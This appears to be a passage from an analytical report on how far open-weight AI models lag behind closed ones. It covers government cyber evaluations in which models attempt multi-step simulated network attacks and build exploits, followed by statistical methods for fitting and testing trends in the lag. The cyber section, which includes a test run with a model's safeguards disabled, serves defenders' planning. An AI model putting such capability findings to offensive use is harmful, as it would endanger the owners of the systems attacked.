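Between January 2025 and spring 2026, the separate benchmarks show a growing gap, ECI shows no clear direction from May 2025 on, and the Intelligence Index shows short recent lags. Changing the starting date or separating private from public tests doesn't make these results agree. The safest reading is that open models stayed roughly as far behind closed models on broad measures and may have fallen further behind on less familiar tasks.

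Evidence since then suggests a shorter lag on general indices. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Mozilla reported a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, whereas the gap had never fallen below six in the first five months of the year. That snapshot came about five weeks after Kimi K3's weights were released and probably didn't include Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the same day, so the gap may have been at a low point when it was measured.

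The 17-benchmark study ended before Kimi K3 came out, so the growing gap it found and the later narrowing could both be real. In the autumn, open models lagged by six to seven months on furniture assembly and cyber tasks, which suggests that any narrowing didn't reach every kind of task. Testing Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the study's eight private benchmarks would show whether open models have caught up there too, or mainly on the tests that make up the general indices.

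## Cyber capability in 2025 and 2026: a case with large jumps

Cyber capability here means how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It is a good place to look for episodes because the open-weight and closed frontiers both moved in large steps in 2026. The evidence is unusually independent, since government institutes in Britain and the United States ran their own tests instead of collecting developers' scores.

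### The lag before the jumps

AISI's July 2026 study tested models on 70 narrow tasks and a set of cyber ranges. A data analyst with little security knowledge might solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest usually require ten years' experience. The cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

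On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. The lags were longer on the cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cyber capability, so DeepSeek's lag was more than seven months.

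AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It is also hard to know why a model stops partway through one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, the ranges partly measure a general weakness of open-weight agents rather than a weakness in security.

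The study probably makes open-weight models look slightly worse than they are. AISI did not tune its setup to maximize their performance, and it gave every model the same number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) rather than the same budget. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with the open-weight models, especially DeepSeek V4 Pro.

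The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with a different method. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and combined scores from several benchmarks using item response theory. It matched the model's cyber capability to Opus 4.6, as AISI's narrow tasks did, but matched its overall capability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by 131 days on cyber and 187 days overall, so a defender relying on a general index would have overestimated the time available by almost two months.

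For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It made those measurements internally and gives only the range, so outsiders can't check whether the lag shrank gradually or all at once. The gap in that period also depended heavily on the test. In figures that CAISI published with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and Claude Opus 4 scored 46.9%. But on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

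AISI matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to closed models that had all come out by February 2026. The best closed models had since made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat them.

### A closed jump of about seven months

The jumps began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations. Before then, no model had completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly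 in new AISI tests*.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump using a Cyber ECI, a version of the capabilities index built from about fifteen security benchmarks. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had rated the two models as equal, partly because they used the older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

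The seven-month estimate compares Mythos Preview with the earlier trend in closed models. Its lead over open-weight models was larger, because they already lagged that trend by four to seven months. The old closed trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026. If open-weight models had kept improving steadily at the same lag, without a jump of their own, they would have reached that level between March and June 2027.

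Epoch AI also found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws than in exploiting them. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a known flaw. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Open-weight models may therefore be much closer to closed ones on discovery than on exploitation, but no benchmark that measures discovery alone is still hard enough to compare the best models.

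### Three open releases

Kimi K3 came first, and AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of it, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench, which tests models on building exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

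Those score gaps are very large, but the time lag was not. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first closed model to complete it. Comparing average steps gives the same lag, but only narrowly. In the spring tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Kimi averaged 17, so Mythos Preview was the first closed model to reach its level. If Kimi had averaged one step fewer, it would have matched Opus 4.6, and the lag would have been 172 days.

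Open-weight models also jumped in cyber capability with GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's own figures, which give the model 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found a similar doubling in exploit development, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

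Z.ai also reported a score of 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, just above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so this small lead is little evidence that open-weight models have caught up with closed ones.

Independent testers found GLM-5.3 more capable at cyber tasks than other open-weight models but less capable than the best closed ones. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in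 controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This 23% rate counts a scenario as solved after any one success, so it isn't comparable with a closed model's average success rate.

GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the Cyber ECI. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and, in April, Mythos Preview at 165 and GPT-5.5 at 162. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Barry's estimate of six to seven months counts back from October, when the weights had already been public for about eight weeks. Counting from the release of the weights, around 28 August, back to Mythos Preview gives a lag at release of 143 days, or 4.7 months. Most of the difference between Barry's figure and AISI's four months for GLM-5.2 is the normal growth of the lag between releases, so comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that open-weight models had slipped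 back badly.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two, using the same agent software, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

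On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These samples are too small to show which model is better, though they make it unlikely that Kimi is far behind. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%.

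Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so the lag at release was 148 days (4.9 months). It could have been longer, because Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If Mythos Preview could have done as well on the new cyber ranges, closed models were already at Kimi's level on 7 April, and the lag was 211 days (6.9 months). Both figures are within AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months, so its conclusion that the gap "has broadly held" since July stands either way. But AISI changed the cyber ranges between the two studies, so it can't rule out a change in the gap of a month or two.

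By then the closed frontier had jumped again. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had just completed AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### Large jumps, similar lags

The table gives the lag at release for each match. The dates and the closed matches come from the tests above.

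| Open-weight model, date of weights | Test | First closed model at its level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 151 days |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June | AISI's first ranges | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 204 days |
| Kimi K3, 27 July | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 111 days |
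| GLM-5.3, about 28 August | Cyber ECI | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 143 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | AISI's new ranges | Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | 148 days |

Open-weight models matched the spring jump in roughly the time they had taken to match earlier, smaller advances. If the lag is a constant five months, a sudden advance in closed models in April is followed by a sudden advance in open models in September, and open models are still five months behind.

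Of the four histories, periodic compression fits the whole sequence best, with the lag dropping once, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and then staying roughly level. A constant lag fits almost as well, because the two ranges overlap and nobody outside AISI can examine the 2025 results. Cycles would require the lag to rise again, which could still happen if open-weight models are slow to match GPT-6 Astra.

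The ranges alone give some support for steady catch-up. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind, GLM-5.2 was 6.7 months behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.9 months behind. But if Mythos Preview could already match Kimi K3.1 Pro, the last figure becomes 6.9 months and the decline disappears. The narrow tasks and the Cyber ECI give gaps of 5.0, 4.3 and 4.7 months, with no clear direction. I would put little weight on a steady decline until AISI or someone else runs Mythos Preview on the new ranges.

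The choice of open-weight model also affects how the gap appears to change over time. Without GLM-5.2, AISI's two studies of the gap would show a lag on the ranges of more than seven months in April and 4.9 months in November, as if the gap had suddenly narrowed. The best general model also isn't always the best at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 was the newer flagship and better than GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 scored over 20 points higher on ExploitBench only a month later. An institute that tested only Moonshot's models would have missed that jump and dated the open-weight advance to November instead of August.

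### Reading the lag as preparation time

Defenders have to plan before they know how long open-weight models will take to match a new closed capability. Planning for the average wait is risky because about half of all waits are usually shorter, and a defender who finishes late is left exposed.

The six lags in the table average 148 days. A plan that assumed this average would have been ready just in time for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 5 days late for GLM-5.3, 17 days late for GLM-5.2 on the narrow tasks and 37 days late for the first open completion of The Last Ones. A plan that assumed a lag of four months, the short end of AISI's range, would have been late only for the completion of The Last Ones, by about 11 days.

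Relying on an average lag does more harm when the lag has recently dropped. In April 2026, a defender with access to Mythos Preview could have planned for a lag of eight months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, and aimed to be ready by 7 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 33 days before that date. Planning for six months, the short end of that range, would have made the defender ready 28 days before the release.

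The next wait could be shorter than any so far. If it comes from the same distribution as the six earlier ones, the chance of that is one in seven. But the six waits share models and tests, so they carry less information than six independent waits would, and the true risk is hard to estimate. It makes sense to finish the most urgent work in much less time than the shortest past wait.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as a match. AISI looks for similar performance, but an attacker may need only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%. For that kind of threat, the date when an open-weight model first completes a range is more relevant than the date when open-weight models become as reliable as closed ones. The ranges have no human defenders responding to the attack, so the results can't show what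 would happen in a well-defended organisation.

For defenders, the gap starts when they get access to a closed model. Organisations outside Anthropic's programme could not use Mythos Preview in April, and the closest equivalent available to them was GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Counted from that date, the wait for an open-weight model to reach 160 on the Cyber ECI was 127 days instead of 143.

Published test results usually come too late to be the signal to start the work. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the weights came out, its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about 20 days after release, and AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro took 34 days. Only the Kimi K3 assessment came out before the weights, by four days. The release of a strong closed model is a much earlier signal.

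For the newest jump, the NCSC expects open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier at some point in 2027, according to Martin. Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra by 23 October 2026, so a four-month lag would end by late February 2027. Defenders should therefore plan for open-weight models to match it in early 2027, although the match may well come later.

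## Testing a trend against a run of episodes

A run of lags seldom shows by eye which of the four histories produced it. An analyst can do better by writing each history as a curve, fitting all four to the same releases and checking which one best predicts releases it hasn't seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this approach on a related question, whether the best models had started to improve faster. Applied to the gap, the procedure has six steps:

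1. List the frontier-setting open releases on one scale and calculate the lag at release for each.
2. Plot those lags against their dates, with one point per release.
3. Fit a constant, a straight line, a single step and a repeated rise and fall.
4. Leave out one release, refit each curve and see how far its prediction misses. Do this for every release in turn, then again using only earlier releases to predict the next one.
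5. Penalise the curves that have more numbers to adjust, because they can follow noise.
6. Repeat the comparison without the most influential release, and on another scale.

### Four curves and fifteen releases

Epoch AI's September 2026 table has enough scores to try this. Starting with Llama 3.1 405B, 15 open-weight models set a new high score among open-weight models. The dates are Epoch AI's, except for Kimi K3. Moonshot launched that model on 16 July but planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), so its lag is measured to 27 July.

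| Open-weight release | Date | First closed model at its level | Lag at release, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 |
| Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 162 |
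| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | o3 | 166 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | o3 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 |

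With t for the time since the first release, the four curves are:

- constant: lag = a
- straight line: lag = a + bt
- single step: lag = a before some date, and a + d from then on
- repeated rise and fall: lag = a + c × sin(2π(t − p)/P)

In the last curve, P is the length of a cycle and p sets its timing. Two years of data is too little to estimate P, so its value has to come from another source. One reasonable value is about 18 months, the average time between the starts of the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

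The best-fitting constant is 136 days. The best-fitting line starts at 64 days and rises by 67 days a year. The best-fitting step rises from 71 to 168 days at some point between January and May 2025. The 18-month wave varies by only 26 days on either side of its midpoint.

The next table compares their predictions. The typical miss is the root mean square error, found by squaring the misses, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The last column is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each number the curve has to estimate:

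BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

n is the number of releases, S is the sum of the squared misses from a curve fitted to every release, and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the date of a step. A lower BIC is better, but by the usual rule of thumb a difference of less than two means little.

| Curve | Estimated numbers | Typical miss on a left-out release | Typical miss on the next release | BIC |
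|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 61 days | 72 days | 124.2 |
| Straight line | 2 | 44 days | 51 days | 115.2 |
| Single step | 3 | 47 days | 43 days | 114.3 |
| 18-month wave | 3 | 67 days | Not calculated | 127.8 |

The next-release column covers the last eight releases, each predicted from all the earlier ones. It leaves out the wave because most of those predictions would require estimating the cycle from less than one full period.

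The constant and the wave do clearly worse than the other two. Neither the line nor the step is better overall. The line predicts left-out releases slightly better, the step predicts the next release slightly better, and their BICs differ by 0.9. The lag on ECI was longer in 2026 than in 2024, but these 15 releases can't show whether it grew steadily or moved up once in early 2025.

Both curves also rise, which is the opposite of catch-up and of what yaroslavvb found on the Intelligence Index, so the last step of the procedure matters as much as the fitting. The last five ECI lags average 164 days, compared with 172 for the five before them, so there is no sign of further widening. A line fitted to the first 14 releases predicted a lag of 214 days for Kimi K3, which was 70 days too long, while the average of those 14 was off by only nine days.

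A wave with an 800-day period fits almost as well as the step does. But the record is only 734 days long, so no part of the wave has repeated, and it is hard to call the rise part of a cycle.

In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability and decided in advance to judge them by how well they predicted the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across three of the measures. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each of those three, so Epoch AI could conclude that progress had sped up but could not determine its current rate.

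### How small a trend the record can show

A flat result may mean that the lag isn't changing, or that there are too few releases to tell. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical error in an estimated trend, separates the two:

standard error = σ ÷ (√n × standard deviation of the dates)

The scatter σ is how far individual lags typically fall from the true trend. For dates spread evenly over a period, their standard deviation is the period's length divided by √12.

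Suppose there are 23 releases over three years, as many as yaroslavvb found, with a scatter of two months. The standard deviation of the dates is 0.87 years, so the standard error is 2 ÷ (4.80 × 0.87), or about 0.48 months per year. For the usual 5% test to detect a trend four times in five, the trend has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to pass the test, plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time). The smallest trend the test would detect that often is therefore about 1.35 months per year, or four months over the three years.

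With 12 releases over 18 months, the standard error rises to 1.33 months per year and the smallest detectable trend rises to 3.7 months per year, or slightly over four after allowing for the small sample. A trend of 3.7 months per year would shorten the lag by 5.6 months over the 18 months, and many estimates put the whole lag at less than that. If open developers went from half a year behind to level with the closed frontier in that time, the test would still miss the trend one time in five.

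Extending the record reduces the standard error much more than adding releases within the same period. Doubling the number of releases cuts it by 29%, while doubling the length of the record at the same release rate cuts it by 65%, because the number of releases and the spread of their dates both double.

A lasting step is easier to detect than a slow trend. If the step falls in the middle of the record and its date is known, the standard error of its estimated size is 2σ/√n. The smallest detectable step is then 2.3 months with 23 releases and 3.2 months with 12.

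Telling a step from a straight line is harder than detecting either. A line through evenly spaced releases accounts for three-quarters of the variation that a step in the middle produces, so only the remaining quarter can separate the two. The step therefore has to be twice as large as one that only needs to be detected, about 4.7 months with 23 releases or 6.5 months with 12. The step in the ECI example was 97 days (3.2 months). The scatter there was smaller, at 1.3 months, but the step would still have needed to be about 110 days to be told apart from a line.

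So the question that matters most for planning, whether the lag changes gradually or in sudden drops, takes the most data to answer. Epoch AI had a similar problem with WeirdML. A single straight line fitted that benchmark best, which could mean that progress there never sped up, but Epoch AI warned that it had little power to detect a break in the trend because it had only about a year of scores from before the first reasoning models.

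### Why real data are weaker than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that each release is independent evidence and that the analyst chose the test before seeing the data, but studies of the gap usually meet neither condition.

One model release can supply many data points. Suppose 15 open models provide 110 measurements at different thresholds, about seven each, and measurements of the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The 110 measurements then carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. An analyst who treats all 110 as independent gets a standard error about half as large as it should be.

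Successive lags can also share a closed model. The 15 open releases in the table match only seven closed release dates. Four in a row match 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and over those four the lag climbs from 100 days to 229. That climb took exactly 129 days, because the lag grows by one day per day while the closed match stays the same. Open developers did take that long to get past o3's level, but this was one slow episode, and the fit treats it as four independent lags.

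A simple check is to keep only the first open release to match each closed date. That leaves seven lags of 33, 91, 34, 100, 173, 140 and 144 days. Their slope is 63 days per year, with a standard error of 16. The upward trend remains, though seven points can't support much more analysis.

Choosing the date of a step after looking at the data makes the step seem more reliable than it is. In the ECI example, a step fixed between January and May 2025 misses left-out releases by 40 days. The table's figure of 47 days is fairer, because the date is estimated again each time a release is left out. Leaving out the May update of DeepSeek-R1, for example, moves the best date to between July and September 2025.

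Fifteen releases leave 14 places where a step in the lag could fall. If the tests at those places were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level by luck would be 51%. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%. One remedy is to shuffle the lags among the dates a few thousand times, find the best step in each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as large as the best step in the real data.

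A break in a trend can be hard to date even when its cause is obvious. Epoch AI dated the recent acceleration in AI progress to April 2024 on ECI and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. It linked both breaks to the rise of reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024.

The choice of benchmark creates the same problem on a larger scale. If 18 independent benchmarks have no real trend, there is a 60% chance that at least one will still show a trend that passes a 5% test. An analyst who picks the most striking chart should require about three standard errors instead of two. Among its 18 benchmarks, Doubleword found a striking drop in the coding lag, from 15 months to one or two, but the lag had grown moderately on most of the others.

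The same caution applies to the starting date. From DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-5.2, yaroslavvb's lags fell by more than four months a year. A decline that large would be detectable in 18 months of data, except that this stretch begins with the longest lag in the series.

Errors in the scores also add noise. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.97 on ECI, just above GPT-4o's 128.80. If it had scored 0.2 points lower, its lag would have been 71 days instead of 33. When Epoch AI fits a trend to the closed frontier, it refits the line in each of 500 resampled versions of the index and uses the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. The same method would work for the lag, but each version would need a new calculation of which models set the frontier and which closed model each open model matches.

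### Leaving out DeepSeek-R1

The quickest way to find out whether a trend depends on a single release is to remove releases one at a time and recalculate the slope. DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious one to test, because its 34-day lag is much shorter than those of the releases around it.

| Period | Slope with DeepSeek-R1 | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | +62 days per year | +13 days per year |
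| From July 2024 | +67 days per year | +60 days per year |

R1 accounts for most of the trend in the series that starts in January 2025. The slope is barely suggestive with R1 included (standard error 33 days per year) and indistinguishable from zero without it (standard error 35 days per year). The apparent growth in the ECI lag since January 2025 therefore mostly reflects how unusually close R1 was to the closed frontier.

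R1 has much less influence in the longer series. Releases at the ends of a period affect the slope most, and the longer series, which starts in July 2024, includes four releases before R1, all with lags of 105 days or less. Removing any single release leaves a slope between 59 and 78 days per year. The rise since mid-2024 therefore doesn't depend on one model, although it does depend on using ECI.

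Removing R1 changes the slope, but that doesn't justify leaving it out, because the release happened and a defender would have had only 34 days to prepare. The check shows that the data support describing one exceptional release followed by ten less unusual ones, but not forecasting that the lag will keep growing by two months a year.

To choose between curves, Epoch AI drops each observation in turn and keeps every curve that beats the one that fits best overall in at least 5% of the trials. It calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test, which is about right for a record this short. Applied to the lag between open-weight and closed models, the method would produce a list of histories that remain possible.

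### Sizing a jump

An analyst who suspects an episode needs a way to say how large it was. AI Impacts, a research group, developed one for its study of sudden advances in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have needed to get as far, minus the time that actually passed:

size of jump = progress made ÷ earlier rate of progress − time since the last record

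In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. An invention has now raised it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a century passed without progress and then 100 years' worth came at once, the discontinuity would be zero.

Net catch-up is AI Impacts' formula measured against the closed frontier instead of the open frontier's own past, so subtracting the elapsed time serves the same purpose in both. The results can differ greatly depending on which baseline is used.

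| Release | Gain in ECI points | Days since the last open record | Jump against earlier open progress | Net catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.60 | 25 | 223 days | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 5.31 | 41 | 119 days | 66 days |

The earlier rate in both rows is measured from Llama 3.1 405B. From that model to DeepSeek-V3, the open frontier gained 4.15 points in 156 days. At that rate, R1's gain of 6.60 points would have taken 248 days, but it took 25, so R1 arrived more than seven months earlier than expected. It brought open models only 71 days closer to the closed frontier, because closed developers had just made the same move to reasoning models. A large jump in open capability is therefore not enough to show an episode of catch-up.

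The size of the jump also depends on where the earlier trend begins. If it starts with R1 instead of Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K3's jump grows from 119 days to 180. But according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. In such cases, AI Impacts asks whether a jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from a trend the earlier data had firmly established, so a jump that disappears under another reasonable trend line doesn't qualify.

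For the open-weight gap, the most useful version compares the new lag with the one that the earlier releases predicted:

size of episode = predicted lag − actual lag

The prediction should come from the curve that fitted best before the release. Kimi K3's actual lag was 144 days, which is 70 days shorter than the line predicted (214), 27 days shorter than the later level of the step (171) and 9 days longer than the constant (135). The step had been predicting best, so 27 days is the fairest estimate of the episode's size. Lags since May 2025 have varied by nearly 40 days around their average, so a difference of 27 days is unremarkable.

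AI Impacts reports jumps of at least ten years' progress and calls those of a hundred years large. These thresholds make no sense for a technology this young. Twice the usual scatter, or roughly 80 days on ECI, is a workable substitute. AI Impacts also keeps the old trend after a single surprising advance and starts a new one only when a second follows. This rule is worth applying to the lag, which means waiting for at least two more releases near the new level before calling a drop lasting. The drop at DeepSeek-R1 fails this test because the next frontier-setting release lagged by 162 days.

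### A forecast with a date

Predictions about future releases are the best test, since nobody can fit a curve to results that don't exist yet. In Doubleword's June 2026 analysis, the falling line on the Intelligence Index put the lag at zero around 3 December 2026, while the flat line through the average of 18 benchmarks implied it would stay just under five months.

The 93 days that Raschka measured on that date, using the Progress Index, are about three months longer than the falling line predicted and nearly two months shorter than the flat one, so the flat forecast came closer. But neither forecast was about the Progress Index, and the index makes a great deal of difference. Kimi K3, for example, had three quite different lags on the day its weights came out:

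| Scale | First closed model at Kimi K3's level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 48 days |
| Progress Index | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 144 days |

The first row follows from the July ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026). Kimi K3 scored 57, about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Only Claude Fable 5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead. Scores near the top were close, and if GPT-5.5 had scored a little higher, the lag would have been 95 days on this index too.

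On the index that Doubleword used, the falling line did better than Raschka's figure suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison noted on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. On those scores, Opus 5.5 was the first closed model to reach Kimi's level, and it was out by 23 October, so the lag on 3 December was at least 41 days. It was probably less than 93 days, because Opus 5.5 seems to have come out after Fable 5.1, the model that Raschka matched to Kimi.

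A lag of 41 to 93 days is closer to the zero projected from the falling line than to five months. But one date can't show whether the lag was still shrinking or had stopped, since yaroslavvb had already measured lags of two to three and a half months on the same index in the spring.

By December, Artificial Analysis had replaced that version of the index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi still trailed the top closed models on the new one. Kimi also trailed them on the Progress Index.

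The flat forecast remains untested, because it was about the average of 18 benchmarks and nobody seems to have published that average for December. Doubleword could test it by rerunning the same code.

A forecast of this kind should specify the index and its version, whether the lag is measured at release or on a given day, and a range. The range will be wide. Even for a release only six weeks away, the line through the first 14 ECI lags predicted a lag of 214 days for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 134 to 293. A single date six months ahead, such as 3 December, is far more precise than the data allow.

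### What the next releases could show

On ECI, frontier-setting open releases have come about every 52 days, so six more would take roughly ten months. The ten lags since May 2025 average 168 days, with a scatter of 38 days. The four histories lead to different predictions.

| History | Next six lags at release | Net catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous catch-up | Fall by similar amounts, apart from scatter | Positive on average, with no single release supplying most of it |
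| Periodic compression | Stay near 168 days, then drop by 80 or more and remain low for at least two further releases | One large gain, with the rest close to zero |
| Constant lag | Mostly between 90 and 245 days, without drift | Gains and losses that tend to alternate and add up to about zero |
| Cycles | Rise over several releases after a large closed advance, then fall back over several more | A run of losses followed by a run of gains |

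The order of gains and losses helps to distinguish random variation around a fixed lag from a cycle. If lags vary at random, an unusually short one will probably be followed by a longer one, so a loss tends to follow a gain. A cycle instead produces a run of gains followed by a run of losses.

With six releases, an analyst could detect a lasting drop of at least about 55 days in the average lag, to around 113 days or less, but could not tell whether the lag was still falling afterwards unless it was falling by about 180 days a year. An analyst who sees a drop should therefore compare the first three releases after it with the next three before deciding whether it is a step or a trend. If open developers have gone longer than usual without a release, the comparison should also include the wait so far.

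Cycles will take the longest to establish. Two full 18-month cycles take three years, and their timing has to match a period specified in advance. The next six releases could count against such a cycle, for instance if a closed developer made a large advance and open models matched it as quickly as usual.

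## What could cause a jump, and whether release data can tell

Even if a drop in the lag passes every test in the previous section, it could have several causes, and the cause affects what to expect next. For example, open developers can copy a particular method only once, but a growing supply of chips could help them for years.

### Copying a new method

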